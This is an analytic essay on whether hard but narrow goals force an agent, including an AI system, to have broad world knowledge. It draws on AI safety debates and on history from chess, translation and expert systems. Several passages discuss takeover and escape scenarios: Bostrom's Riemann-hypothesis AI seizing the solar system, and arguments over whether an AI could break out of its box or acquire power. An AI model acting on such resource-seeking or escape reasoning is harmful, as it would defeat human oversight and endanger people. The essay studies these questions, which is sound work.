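# Do narrow goals require broad knowledge when the task is hard?

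## The claim and the view it opposes

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its goal can be narrow, such as proving one theorem or finding a drug for one disease, and still be extremely hard to reach. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much such an agent has to know. Some hold that anything able to solve a very hard problem must understand a good deal about the world, however narrow the problem seems. Others hold that a narrow task requires only narrow thinking, and that a system could be superhuman at its one job and ignorant of everything else. Both groups care about the answer because an AI system that understands people, institutions and its own circumstances would be much harder to control than one that understands only proteins.

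Fermat's Last Theorem is simple to state, but its proof uses mathematics with no obvious connection to the statement. Pierre de Fermat wrote around 1637 that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A schoolchild can follow this. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey noticed that a counterexample with a prime exponent p would give rise to an unusual elliptic curve (a curve whose equation sets y² equal to a cubic in x), y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Ken Ribet then proved that this curve could not be "modular", which means that it could not correspond to a certain kind of highly symmetric function from complex analysis. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the proof by showing that every curve in a class that includes Frey's is modular. So the curve cannot exist, and neither can the counterexample.

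Goal scope is how much of the world the goal itself refers to. Fermat's equation refers only to whole numbers, so a goal about it has a tiny scope, while the welfare of a country would be a goal of wide scope. Task difficulty is a separate quantity, the amount of search, missing information or learning that stands between the agent and the goal. An agent's world model is whatever knowledge, explicit or implicit, lets it predict how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions. The breadth of a world model is how many subjects or parts of the world it covers, not how accurate it is on each. A program that predicts tides has a narrow and very accurate world model, roughly the reverse of a well-read teenager's, which is broad but less accurate.

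The claim is that task difficulty, not goal scope, determines how broad an agent's world model must be. Opponents usually have in mind a bounded task, one with a fixed statement, a fixed set of allowed moves and a clear test of success. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in a formal proof language is a bounded task, since the rules of inference are the allowed moves and a program checks the proof. The two sides disagree about whether bounded cognition, which is reasoning that uses knowledge of only one domain, is still enough for bounded tasks that are very hard.

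### What "needs" can mean

A task can "need" knowledge in different senses. One is knowledge in the solution, which is what one must know to state and check the finished answer. For Wiles's proof, a human reader needs a large part of modern number theory, but a program that checks a fully formal version needs only the definitions and the rules of inference. A shorter proof by quite different means may also exist, so the length and breadth of the known proof may not be common to every solution.

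Knowledge used in the search is what a limited agent must know to find the answer in the time it has. Suppose an heir inherits a safe with a twelve-digit combination. With unlimited time, the heir would need no such knowledge, since trying one combination a second would get through them all in about 31,700 years. To open the safe this week, the heir could try birthdays and phone numbers that a late uncle was fond of, which takes knowledge of the family, or a locksmith could work out the combination from the feel of the dial, which takes knowledge only of safes. Difficulty makes knowledge valuable in both cases, but only the heir's method uses knowledge of anything other than locks.

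Knowledge used in learning is what the agent had to pick up before it could search at all. The locksmith learned the trade by talking to an older locksmith, reading manuals and practising on cheap padlocks, but uses very little of the conversation when turning the dial.

This last distinction matters in practice for AI, because developers can train a system on one thing and use it for another. Developers build and train a specialised system for a single domain, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model learns from text and tasks in many domains, and somebody then applies it to one of them. When a general-purpose model proves a theorem, the proof alone doesn't show whether the recipes in its training data were useless or helped make it good at following a long sequence of instructions.

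### Where the difficulty comes from

Some problems are hard only because there are so many possibilities to check, even though the problem statement contains all the relevant information. For example, a computer could in principle find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000, and a formal version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be far longer than that. Knowledge shortens the search in such cases, but enough computing power could replace it.

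A task can also be hard because information is missing. A chemist cannot deduce from known facts whether a new molecule will harm the liver of one patient in a thousand. Somebody has to give the drug to people and observe the effects, and computing power cannot replace that observation. The missing facts may all belong to one subject, however, so a shortage of information forces an agent to learn something new but not necessarily to learn about many things.

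A task can also be hard because it requires a long chain of actions with little feedback. Suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each step, only one of them right. An agent that learns after every choice whether it was right needs at most 200 tries, while one that learns only at the end whether the whole chain was right may need 10²⁰. The second agent can't judge a half-finished attempt unless it draws on theory, experience with similar problems, or easier versions of the same problem.

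Real tasks combine these difficulties. A mathematician halfway through a proof has an enormous number of possible next steps and almost no sign of whether the last month's work was on the right track. A drug developer has both problems and too little data.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a related distinction in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. In a narrow domain, he said, a system can memorise a lot of heuristics, or the weights of its neural network can hold all the information it will use. Long time horizons, a wide range of environments or scarce data rule that out, and the system then has to "get more out of less". This is a good reason to expect hard tasks to require general methods of reasoning, but a weaker reason to expect them to require broad factual knowledge, since even a method as general as proof by induction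 contains no facts about subjects such as geography.

### How a hard task could draw in broad knowledge

Advocates of the claim have to explain why a hard task in one area would require knowledge of other areas. They have three explanations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Facts that seem unrelated to a problem can turn out to be relevant. Frey's curve, for example, came from a part of mathematics that had no visible connection with Fermat's equation. An agent cannot tell in advance which distant facts it will need, so it helps to know many. An opponent can answer that an agent uses only a few of the facts it knows, and that a system with more computing power might rebuild those few from scratch. The example is also limited because Wiles's proof stays within mathematics.

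A skill may also be learnable only by way of other skills. A curriculum orders training tasks so that easier ones make harder ones learnable. In open-ended learning, the process keeps producing new tasks or skills instead of training only on a fixed target, and some of these may turn out to be stepping stones to a skill that direct practice would never have reached. This supports breadth only if some of the necessary stepping stones lie outside the target domain, and they can all lie inside it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at Go in 2017, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate as it did. This gave it a curriculum made up entirely of games of Go.

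The remaining explanation is that a hard project takes money, machines, materials and cooperation, and runs into problems nobody planned for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme illustration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system has one final goal, to settle the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. To settle it, the AI turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

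More computation raises the chance of settling the question, and the goal includes no penalty for using matter, energy or human life. So more hardware is worth having as long as some chance of failure remains. Some chance always remains, because even with a proof, the system could have made a mistake and could check again. To get that hardware, it would have to know about mining, rocketry and chip manufacture, and about the humans who would try to stop it, even though its goal refers only to a function of complex numbers.

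However, the thought experiment is a weaker argument about what an agent *needs* than it first appears. Bostrom starts from an agent that already understands the solar system and asks what it would do. It does not follow that an agent without that understanding would fail. Broad knowledge changes which plans look attractive. If a resourceful adult had to beat a chess grandmaster by next week, the obvious and easy first step would be to get a chess program, but a program that can only output legal moves has no such indirect option.

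These explanations also lead to different kinds of breadth. A number theorist who has to learn complex analysis gains breadth within a field, while a drug designer who needs chemistry, statistics and the rules for clinical trials needs breadth across fields. Neither kind includes knowledge of an agent's own physical and social situation, which for an AI system means where its hardware is, who operates it, what those people want and how they would react to a surprise. The need for resources leads directly to this knowledge, but the need for distant theorems does not. This is also the knowledge that would make a misbehaving system hard to stop. Showing that a hard theorem takes ten branches of mathematics therefore does not establish whether the prover must understand its operators.

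### Hard science and its obstacles

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (2024), Barnett and Gillen argue from the nature of large scientific projects that hard tasks require broad knowledge, even when the goal is narrow. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. The report concerns AI systems that could automate, or enormously speed up, work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project.

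In this argument, a "hard task" has four features. The search space is large, and only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions succeed. The task is outcome-oriented, meaning that whoever sets it can describe the result but not the steps. Asking someone to produce a cake and work out how is more outcome-oriented than asking them to follow an exact recipe. For cancer, the outcome might be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, and nobody can write down the actions that lead there. The task is also novel, so the system must do things its initial training did not cover, and diverse, so it needs a wide range of skills.

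They argue from these properties that nobody can equip a system in advance for everything it will meet. Discoveries change the course of the research, so much of the work has to happen in sequence. The obstacles are unpredictable and often unlike earlier ones. A programmer may have to invent a data structure to fit the constraints of one problem, or a scientist may have to sort through a messy debate about which data are real before choosing an experiment. A system that can handle such problems must learn new facts and skills as it works, and Barnett and Gillen conclude that its behaviour will be well described as pushing towards an outcome. They go on to explain why they expect that outcome to be one its developers did not intend.

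One problem with using this as evidence that difficulty produces breadth is that diversity is part of the definition. If a task counts as hard only when it takes a wide range of skills, no experiment could find a hard task that takes only a few. Barnett and Gillen acknowledge this, saying that they do not mean every task a human would find difficult. They also allow that AI systems could be both useful and safe on simpler work such as routine programming. The substantive question is which problems meet this definition.

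Barnett and Gillen's examples differ in how diverse the obstacles were. Beside the Manhattan Project, they list the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The people who built the atomic bomb had to deal with metallurgy, procurement, secrecy and a labour force of many thousands. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone, and his obstacles were mathematical. They were certainly novel, but whether they were diverse depends on whether one counts branches of mathematics or parts of the world. Barnett and Gillen's informal scale of novelty shows the same difference between novelty and diversity. It runs from copying training data, through finding Go strategies that nobody had seen before, to inventing special relativity from nothing, and a Go program can move some way up it while working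 only on Go.

Even people who expect catastrophe by default can treat the theorem and the engineering project differently. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records a 2021 written debate between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how far AI could advance before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Gillen wrote their report, could easily imagine a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He was much less comfortable with one that designed tiny machines for protein-based factories to build, and called the two "legitimately different orders of problem". He was discussing which abilities could change the balance of power in the world, not breadth of knowledge, but his remark still fits badly with any version of the claim in which difficulty alone makes broad knowledge necessary.

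### Bounded services with broad knowledge

The best-developed alternative comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a single set of aims. He proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of "services". Rohin Shah's summary of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources, in bounded time. When a new task comes up, a service that makes other services either trains a new system for it or combines existing ones. The collection can then do anything that any of its members can do or build, though no single member has to do everything.

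Shah explains that Drexler expects each service to stay focused because strong optimisation for a task tends to remove whatever does not help with it. Engineers who optimise a vehicle for speed or for carrying passengers end up with a racing car or a bus, rather than a generally capable vehicle. Training should likewise remove any process inside a service that spends its effort on odd long-range plans, because those plans almost never improve the score.

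Drexler holds that a system can safely focus on one task while having broad knowledge of the world, even at a superhuman level. His main example is translation. Shah notes that a superhuman translator would count as a service even though it would need a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. In correspondence that Shah published with his permission, Drexler added that flexible computation is useful for bounded tasks regardless of the "scope of required knowledge". He also separates learning from competence and allows that open-ended learning can build skills which people then apply to bounded tasks. He therefore concedes a good deal to the other side about knowledge, but disputes the step from broad knowledge to broad aims.

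Translation, however, is weak evidence for the claim about difficulty. A translator needs broad knowledge because the sentences can be about anything, and even an easy sentence about carburettors takes some knowledge of carburettors. The breadth comes from the variety of the inputs, which a theorem lacks, so translation shows that a bounded task can need broad knowledge but not that difficulty is the cause.

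Composition has its own weakness, which Wei Dai raised in the discussion under Shah's summary. Suppose someone wants a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train on, and history is a poor guide to situations that have never occurred. A narrow system would probably miss the new consequences. A general-purpose reasoner might catch them, but anyone who has one can use it in place of many of the services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such a service would work, and that he was extrapolating from how AI had so far taken on increasingly complex tasks one domain at a time.

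In the same discussion, Peter McCluskey read Drexler as wanting people to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower subtasks before handing any of them to software. That keeps each subtask bounded, but somebody still has to know enough about the whole problem to divide it sensibly. The planner now needs the broad knowledge instead of the workers, much like the director of a research institute, who understands why each department exists. The services picture leaves open whether the planner's knowledge must be deep as well as broad.

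Shah doubted that collections of separate parts would stay competitive. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken those that engineers assembled from hand-designed pieces, and he expected the same to happen elsewhere once computing power and data allowed. This has partly happened with large language models, since a single network now handles tasks that would once have had separate programs. Drexler (2023), in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, judged that his abstract model fitted the new reality "quite well", while admitting that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Both judgments seem fair. People do mostly use these models for bounded tasks that draw on a great deal of background knowledge, as he said was possible, but his idea that broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused ones looks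 less secure.

### The Go program that stays on the board

In the same discussion, a commenter writing as ESRogs made the purest argument for bounded cognition, in reply to Donald Hobson. Hobson had disputed the idea that training would eliminate strange plans. He argued that any box people build for an AI system is full of holes, and that people cannot even say in general what counts as a hole. ESRogs gave AlphaZero as a counterexample, and thought that if DeepMind simply kept training it at Go, it could become superhuman by an enormous margin without ever reaching out into the physical world to get more computing power.

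AlphaZero's design explains why this is plausible. Its network receives the stones on the board and the recent moves, and returns a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those numbers to look ahead, and training adjusts the network to match the results of the search and of the finished games. The inputs carry no information about the price of electricity or an engineer's mood, so the network cannot learn about either. A network that used some of its capacity on them would play slightly worse Go.

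ESRogs allowed for one exception in theory, which was that with enough computation the program might happen on a sequence of moves that crashed its own software. But such crashes should appear long before anything as intricate as an escape, and either might require more computation than is attainable. Shah added that, on his reading of Drexler, competence in a domain takes experience in that domain. In practice, a system would have to try breaking out several times before it got good at it. The first clumsy attempts would make it lose games, so training would suppress the behaviour before it could improve.

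Hobson objected that an algorithm that gets stuck so easily is neither very intelligent nor very useful. Humans, he said, can often see that a good plan must lie in some direction and carry it out correctly the first time. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which would play perfect chess once told the rules. Shah answered that nobody had any idea how to build anything remotely like it. Hobson also conceded that existing algorithms mostly follow the local slope of their reward, although a few had exploited glitches in their environments in a way that looked a little like breaking out.

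ESRogs and Hobson were partly talking about different things. ESRogs's argument is about a system whose whole experience is one game, and it seems right for that system. Hobson's is about a planner that already has general knowledge and applies it to the game. A hard enough problem might force developers to build such a planner. AlphaZero doesn't rule that out, because Go is hard in only some of the ways a task can be. Its rules are complete, so no information is missing. Each game ends with a clear result within a few hundred moves, and the program can play millions of them for only the cost of electricity. ESRogs saw the limits of the example and asked two questions that are still the right ones. How much less bounded can a task become before a system trained on it loses its focus? And how general a system can people make by combining focused parts?

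DeepMind's staff gathered the computing power for AlphaZero, using knowledge of chips, budgets and data centres that the program itself did not need. AlphaZero's world model was therefore extremely narrow if the agent is the program alone, but very broad if the agent also includes the company that built it. Another AI system would need some of the staff's knowledge only if it had to secure its own hardware. Part of the disagreement about what hard tasks require is therefore about what counts as part of the agent.

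### Good at science, worse at power

Ngo has defended a position between these. He took an argument that any search for a plan to cure cancer would tend to turn up dangerous, power-seeking plans, and replaced curing cancer with other goals, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster, settling the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every goal, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Its advocates therefore need to explain what about curing cancer makes the argument work. Saying that curing cancer is harder isn't enough without some idea of where the threshold of difficulty lies and why.

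One answer is that whether a task requires broad knowledge depends on its isolation from the world as well as its difficulty. Chess and the Riemann hypothesis are isolated from human affairs in a way that founding a company is not. But how isolated a task is depends on how it is worded. A program that trades shares extremely well might create a company worth a billion dollars while knowing about little except prices. If the company must instead sell a real product in an established industry, against competitors who respond, it is hard to see how a system could succeed without a good model of other people's plans.

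Ngo expects any AI system capable of a lot of groundbreaking science to be broad by the standards of around 2022, when he was writing. But he hopes its relative strengths will differ from ours. Humans took over the planet without settling the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had shaped them to build societies rather than do number theory. An AI system could instead be strong at science and comparatively weak at acquiring power, and it could do useful work as soon as it was capable enough to do the science. He grants that a sufficiently general and capable system could take power even if that were the thing it did worst.

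Ngo's position fits the distinction between kinds of breadth better than either of the simpler positions. It allows for wide knowledge across the sciences and leaves open how much a system must understand about its own situation or be able to do about it. It is also the most vulnerable to facts about how developers train their systems, since a model that learns from most of the text on the internet will learn a good deal about people and AI laboratories whether or not any scientific task requires it.

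### What would count as evidence

A single specialised system that solves a very hard problem, with nothing from outside the field in its training or design, would refute the claim that hard tasks always require broad knowledge. A general-purpose model that solves such a problem is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model has broad knowledge whether or not the task requires it. To show that the task requires this knowledge, someone has to remove it and find that performance falls.

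The most informative experiment would compare two systems with the same architecture and training compute, one trained only within the field and the other trained broadly. Both would be tested on problems in that field, ranging from easy to very hard. If the claim is right, the broad system's lead should grow with difficulty. A constant lead would mean that breadth helps, but not because the problems are hard. If the narrow system caught up when given more time to search, that would show that computing power can replace outside knowledge. And if developers could remove the outside knowledge from the broad system after training without harming its results, the knowledge would have mattered for learning but not for the search.

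A commenter on Shah's summary, lemonhope, suggested looking inside the networks instead. The experiment would train two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, connect their internal layers, and measure how much weight training places on the connections. Heavy use of the connections would suggest that the tasks share something, but it would not show that either network needs the other. Light use might only mean that training had failed to find what the tasks share.

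Barnett and Gillen's version could be tested against records of what held up hard projects. If proofs stall almost entirely on mathematical problems, while drug programmes stall on problems of biology, manufacturing, regulation and money, then "hard tasks" covers two classes of problem and their conclusion applies only to the second. A major discovery by a collection of focused systems would support Drexler's view, provided no member, including human planners, understood the whole. It would weaken his view if single integrated models kept beating such collections on bounded tasks at equal cost.

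Ngo's hope can also be tested, though testing it takes time and carries some danger. If it is correct, then as models improve at science, their ability to understand and manipulate their own circumstances will lag behind. Developers can measure both abilities in each new model. If the two rise together even in systems trained mainly on science, those systems don't have the comparative weakness he was counting on.

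## Earlier predictions about which tasks need general knowledge

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted which tasks would require a machine to have something like general intelligence. Some of these predictions are specific enough to score. Their advantage over later arguments is that nobody could fit them to a known result. But there are few of them, and most came from people who already had strong views about what thinking is.

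### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual activity. There are something like 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so no machine can look at all of them, and human masters look at very few. The three reasoned that a strong program would have to be selective in the way people are, and that whatever made it good at selecting would reveal a lot about thinking in general.

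In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about self-reference and the mind, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and a temperament to go with it. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. On this view, a hard enough task requires broad abilities even when the goal is as narrow as checkmate.

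IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It won mainly by examining a very large number of positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts its speed at 200 million positions a second and the human player's at two. At the end of each line of play, a formula scored the position by adding up features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Deep Blue's builders took many of these features from chess books and added others to address known weaknesses of earlier programs.

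Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. It isn't obvious that this would help much. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines that one of the players would already have avoided, and at best it reduces the factor to √35, or about 6. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in speed adds log 1000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 half-moves.

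Those few half-moves made a large difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that a machine could never search the whole game, but to win it only has to search further than its opponent, and it can use a chess-specific formula to evaluate the positions where its search stops. The knowledge Deep Blue used in its search was all about chess, so an enormous search space does not by itself mean that a program needs general knowledge.

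Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer even the elementary question of whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he also thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to work out the program's weaknesses and then exploiting them. A revised Deep Blue won the rematch about a year later, which undercut this evidence. Davis had allowed for such a loss, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That seems right, but it is a claim about what general intelligence is good for, whereas Hofstadter's prediction was about what chess requires. Hofstadter himself told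 the *New York Times* in 1996 that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

### Translation and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early full-time researcher on machine translation, came to believe that his colleagues were pursuing an impossible goal. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, bases the argument on one short story. A boy, John, is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

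Bar-Hillel argued that readers choose the right meaning of "pen" because they know roughly how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and this fact is not in the grammar, the neighbouring words or a dictionary. When he put the example to colleagues, they tended to ask why one could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that each new sentence would require another fact, until the machine needed a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called utterly chimerical. Storing the facts would also not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such things when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences on the same occasions.

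Bar-Hillel's main target was a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver had circulated in 1949, which started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver suggested that seeing enough words on either side of an ambiguous word is sufficient to settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true for an intelligent reader who uses what they already know. He thought Weaver had applied the idea to computers without noticing that they were not such readers.

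Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he warned against taking comfort from partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If a program narrows this to four doubtful words with three renderings each, only 81 combinations are left, but he expected the remainder to take many times the effort already made, and a few per cent to stay out of reach for ever. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself among a growing minority who felt quite certain that fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach" the work of qualified human translators.

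The argument's first prediction, that good translation requires broad knowledge of the world, has held up much better than its second, that no machine can have such knowledge. The second was wrong. General-purpose models now correctly interpret the example of the box and the pen, and they translate most ordinary text between widely used languages well enough that many people never use a human translator.

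Engineers achieved good machine translation by using statistics rather than by writing the kind of encyclopaedia Bar-Hillel had described. His longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, includes a section criticising the overestimation of statistics. In the late 1980s a group at IBM set aside hand-written grammar and used the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. Neural networks overtook this method in the mid-2010s. The Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, began as a translation system in 2017. Its developers at Google trained one version on about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and another on about 36 million English-French pairs.

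The same developers showed that the network could handle a problem similar to Bar-Hillel's. In the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" refers to the animal, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the street. The French word for "it" has to match the gender of the noun it refers to, so the translator must work out which noun that is. The network got both versions right. No engineer had programmed in the fact that streets don't get tired, but the network had learned something that served the same purpose from translated sentences alone.

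It is hard to say whether that training was narrow or broad, because the network learned only one task but its sentences came from parliamentary debates, news and web pages about almost everything. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that a translation system had reached human parity on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then found that evaluators preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents instead of isolated sentences. Keeping a document consistent requires understanding what it is about, so this is roughly where Bar-Hillel would have expected a machine to fall short. By 2024, general-purpose models with much broader training were among the leaders in the field's annual translation competition. But they are also far larger than the earlier networks and can take in longer texts, so their success doesn't show how much of the improvement came from broader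 training.

A system that has already learned from enough other text can work out a word's meaning from the words around it, so Weaver was closer to the truth about machines than Bar-Hillel allowed. Bar-Hillel was still more accurate about the task itself, which he said requires general knowledge.

A four-year-old understands the sentence about the pen, so, as with Drexler's superhuman translator, the need for breadth comes from the variety of the sentences and not from their difficulty. Starting in 1977, a Canadian program called METEO translated public weather forecasts from English into French with a small vocabulary and hand-written rules. Most of its output needed no correction, but it would have been useless for translating the sentence about John and his toy box. The languages and much of the grammar are the same, but a forecast refers to only a small and predictable part of the world.

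### Expert systems and their edges

Expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, apply if-then rules that programmers write down after interviewing specialists. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading figures in this work, drew general lessons from it in a 1987 conference paper, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their "Knowledge Principle" is that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to its domain. They stress the word "specific" because, in their view, general methods of reasoning do not narrow a search enough to be useful on their own.

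Their best evidence is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the geometry of connections alone allows 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduce the number to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces, reduce it to 1,284,792, and further chemical principles to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows which atoms are near each other, leave only one.

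All the knowledge in that sequence is chemistry. The Knowledge Principle doesn't always require broad knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum write in their abstract that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates, but that "world" can be very small. They estimate that many useful tasks are narrow enough for 50 to 1,000 rules to reach the level of an ordinary practitioner. Mycin, a program that recommended antibiotics, had about 500 rules. In a blinded comparison on meningitis cases, published in 1979, outside specialists rated 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, while none of the Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored above 62.5%. On this evidence, narrow knowledge was enough for a task that takes people years of training.

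Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. For example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, then look for a leak by analogy with water pipes, and finally try switching the device off and on or hitting it. Expert systems have no such knowledge to fall back on, so they work at a high level within their domain but become completely incompetent just outside it, which Lenat and Feigenbaum call brittleness.

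One of their examples is stronger evidence than the other. In the weaker one, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body has measles. But nobody takes a car to a dermatologist, and a receptionist would know enough to turn one away. In the stronger example, a program schedules the machines in a factory, and someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. People see at once that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. The scheduler's designers left out facts about solid plates and falling objects because in normal conditions those details only slow the program down. This problem arises inside the task, much like the unpredictable obstacles in Barnett and Gillen's account of hard science.

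John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had found a similar gap in Mycin. When he told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration first. Mycin lacked medical knowledge here, not knowledge from outside medicine. McCarthy thought the program could still be useful because the doctor using it would know what else to do. A program with limited knowledge can thus do its job well because the person using it knows more, and its test scores don't measure how much that person contributes.

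The most direct evidence on hard, narrow goals comes from Lenat's own programs, AM and Eurisko. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding good new concepts. Eurisko extended the approach to half a dozen fields over several thousand hours of computing. Lenat and Feigenbaum conclude that the work was finally limited by the lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning the everyday facts that people assume everyone else knows. In their view, neither computing time nor ways of representing knowledge was the final limit.

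This explanation has not been established, because there was no version of AM with common sense to compare with the original. It would be striking if true, since inventing mathematical concepts is about as far from everyday life as a task can be. But AM might equally have stalled because it needed more mathematics. Lenat and John Seely Brown had earlier offered a third explanation. They suggested that AM did well at first because small changes to short programs in its programming language, Lisp, often produced meaningful mathematical concepts, and that this stopped working once the concepts became more complicated. Lenat and Feigenbaum say they would have called the Breadth Hypothesis a principle if they had as much hard evidence for it as for the other principle.

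Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected that joining many expert systems would take something close to the full stock of common knowledge, which conflicts with Drexler's picture of many focused services working together. Engineers had hoped to connect hundreds of these systems into a much more capable whole, but that didn't happen because each system simplified the world in its own way. One might handle time or people's beliefs with a shortcut that other systems couldn't interpret. This is a serious objection to combining narrow systems, though it applies most strongly to systems that people write separately by hand. Today's software agents can pass each other instructions in ordinary language, but only because each already has the broad knowledge that understanding language requires.

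### The encyclopaedia project and Smith's reply

Lenat acted on the hypothesis with Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, in effect building the encyclopaedia that Bar-Hillel had thought absurd. The team went through encyclopaedia articles sentence by sentence and recorded what the writer had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that fewer than a million entries would make a significant difference, and that this would take about 200 person-years of work and $50 million over a decade. They expected the system to learn mainly by reading after that, and to match the breadth and depth of human knowledge in roughly another decade.

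Cyc grew far past a million entries, but its staff were still adding to it by hand more than thirty years later, and the predicted phase of rapid learning from text never arrived. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that learning could not supply the first large body of knowledge, because a system that knows little learns slowly. Language models, however, began with almost no knowledge and acquired their breadth by predicting text. Like Bar-Hillel, Lenat and Feigenbaum were far better at saying what knowledge ordinary language requires than at saying how a machine would acquire it.

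The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a more basic objection to the project in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, identifies Smith's central concern as disembodiment. Lenat and Feigenbaum assumed that one could first list the concepts people use and leave others to explain how those concepts connect with the world. Smith doubted that the two jobs could be separated. If having the concept of a pen requires many background abilities in perceiving, acting and reasoning, then most of the work is explaining how the concept refers to pens, and storing the word in a machine with a list of facts accomplishes little of it.

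David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, compares this with the more radical view of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that carefully tuned control systems without concepts could produce most behaviour that seems to require world knowledge. In his view, people who describe a task often mistakenly think it needs encyclopaedic knowledge.

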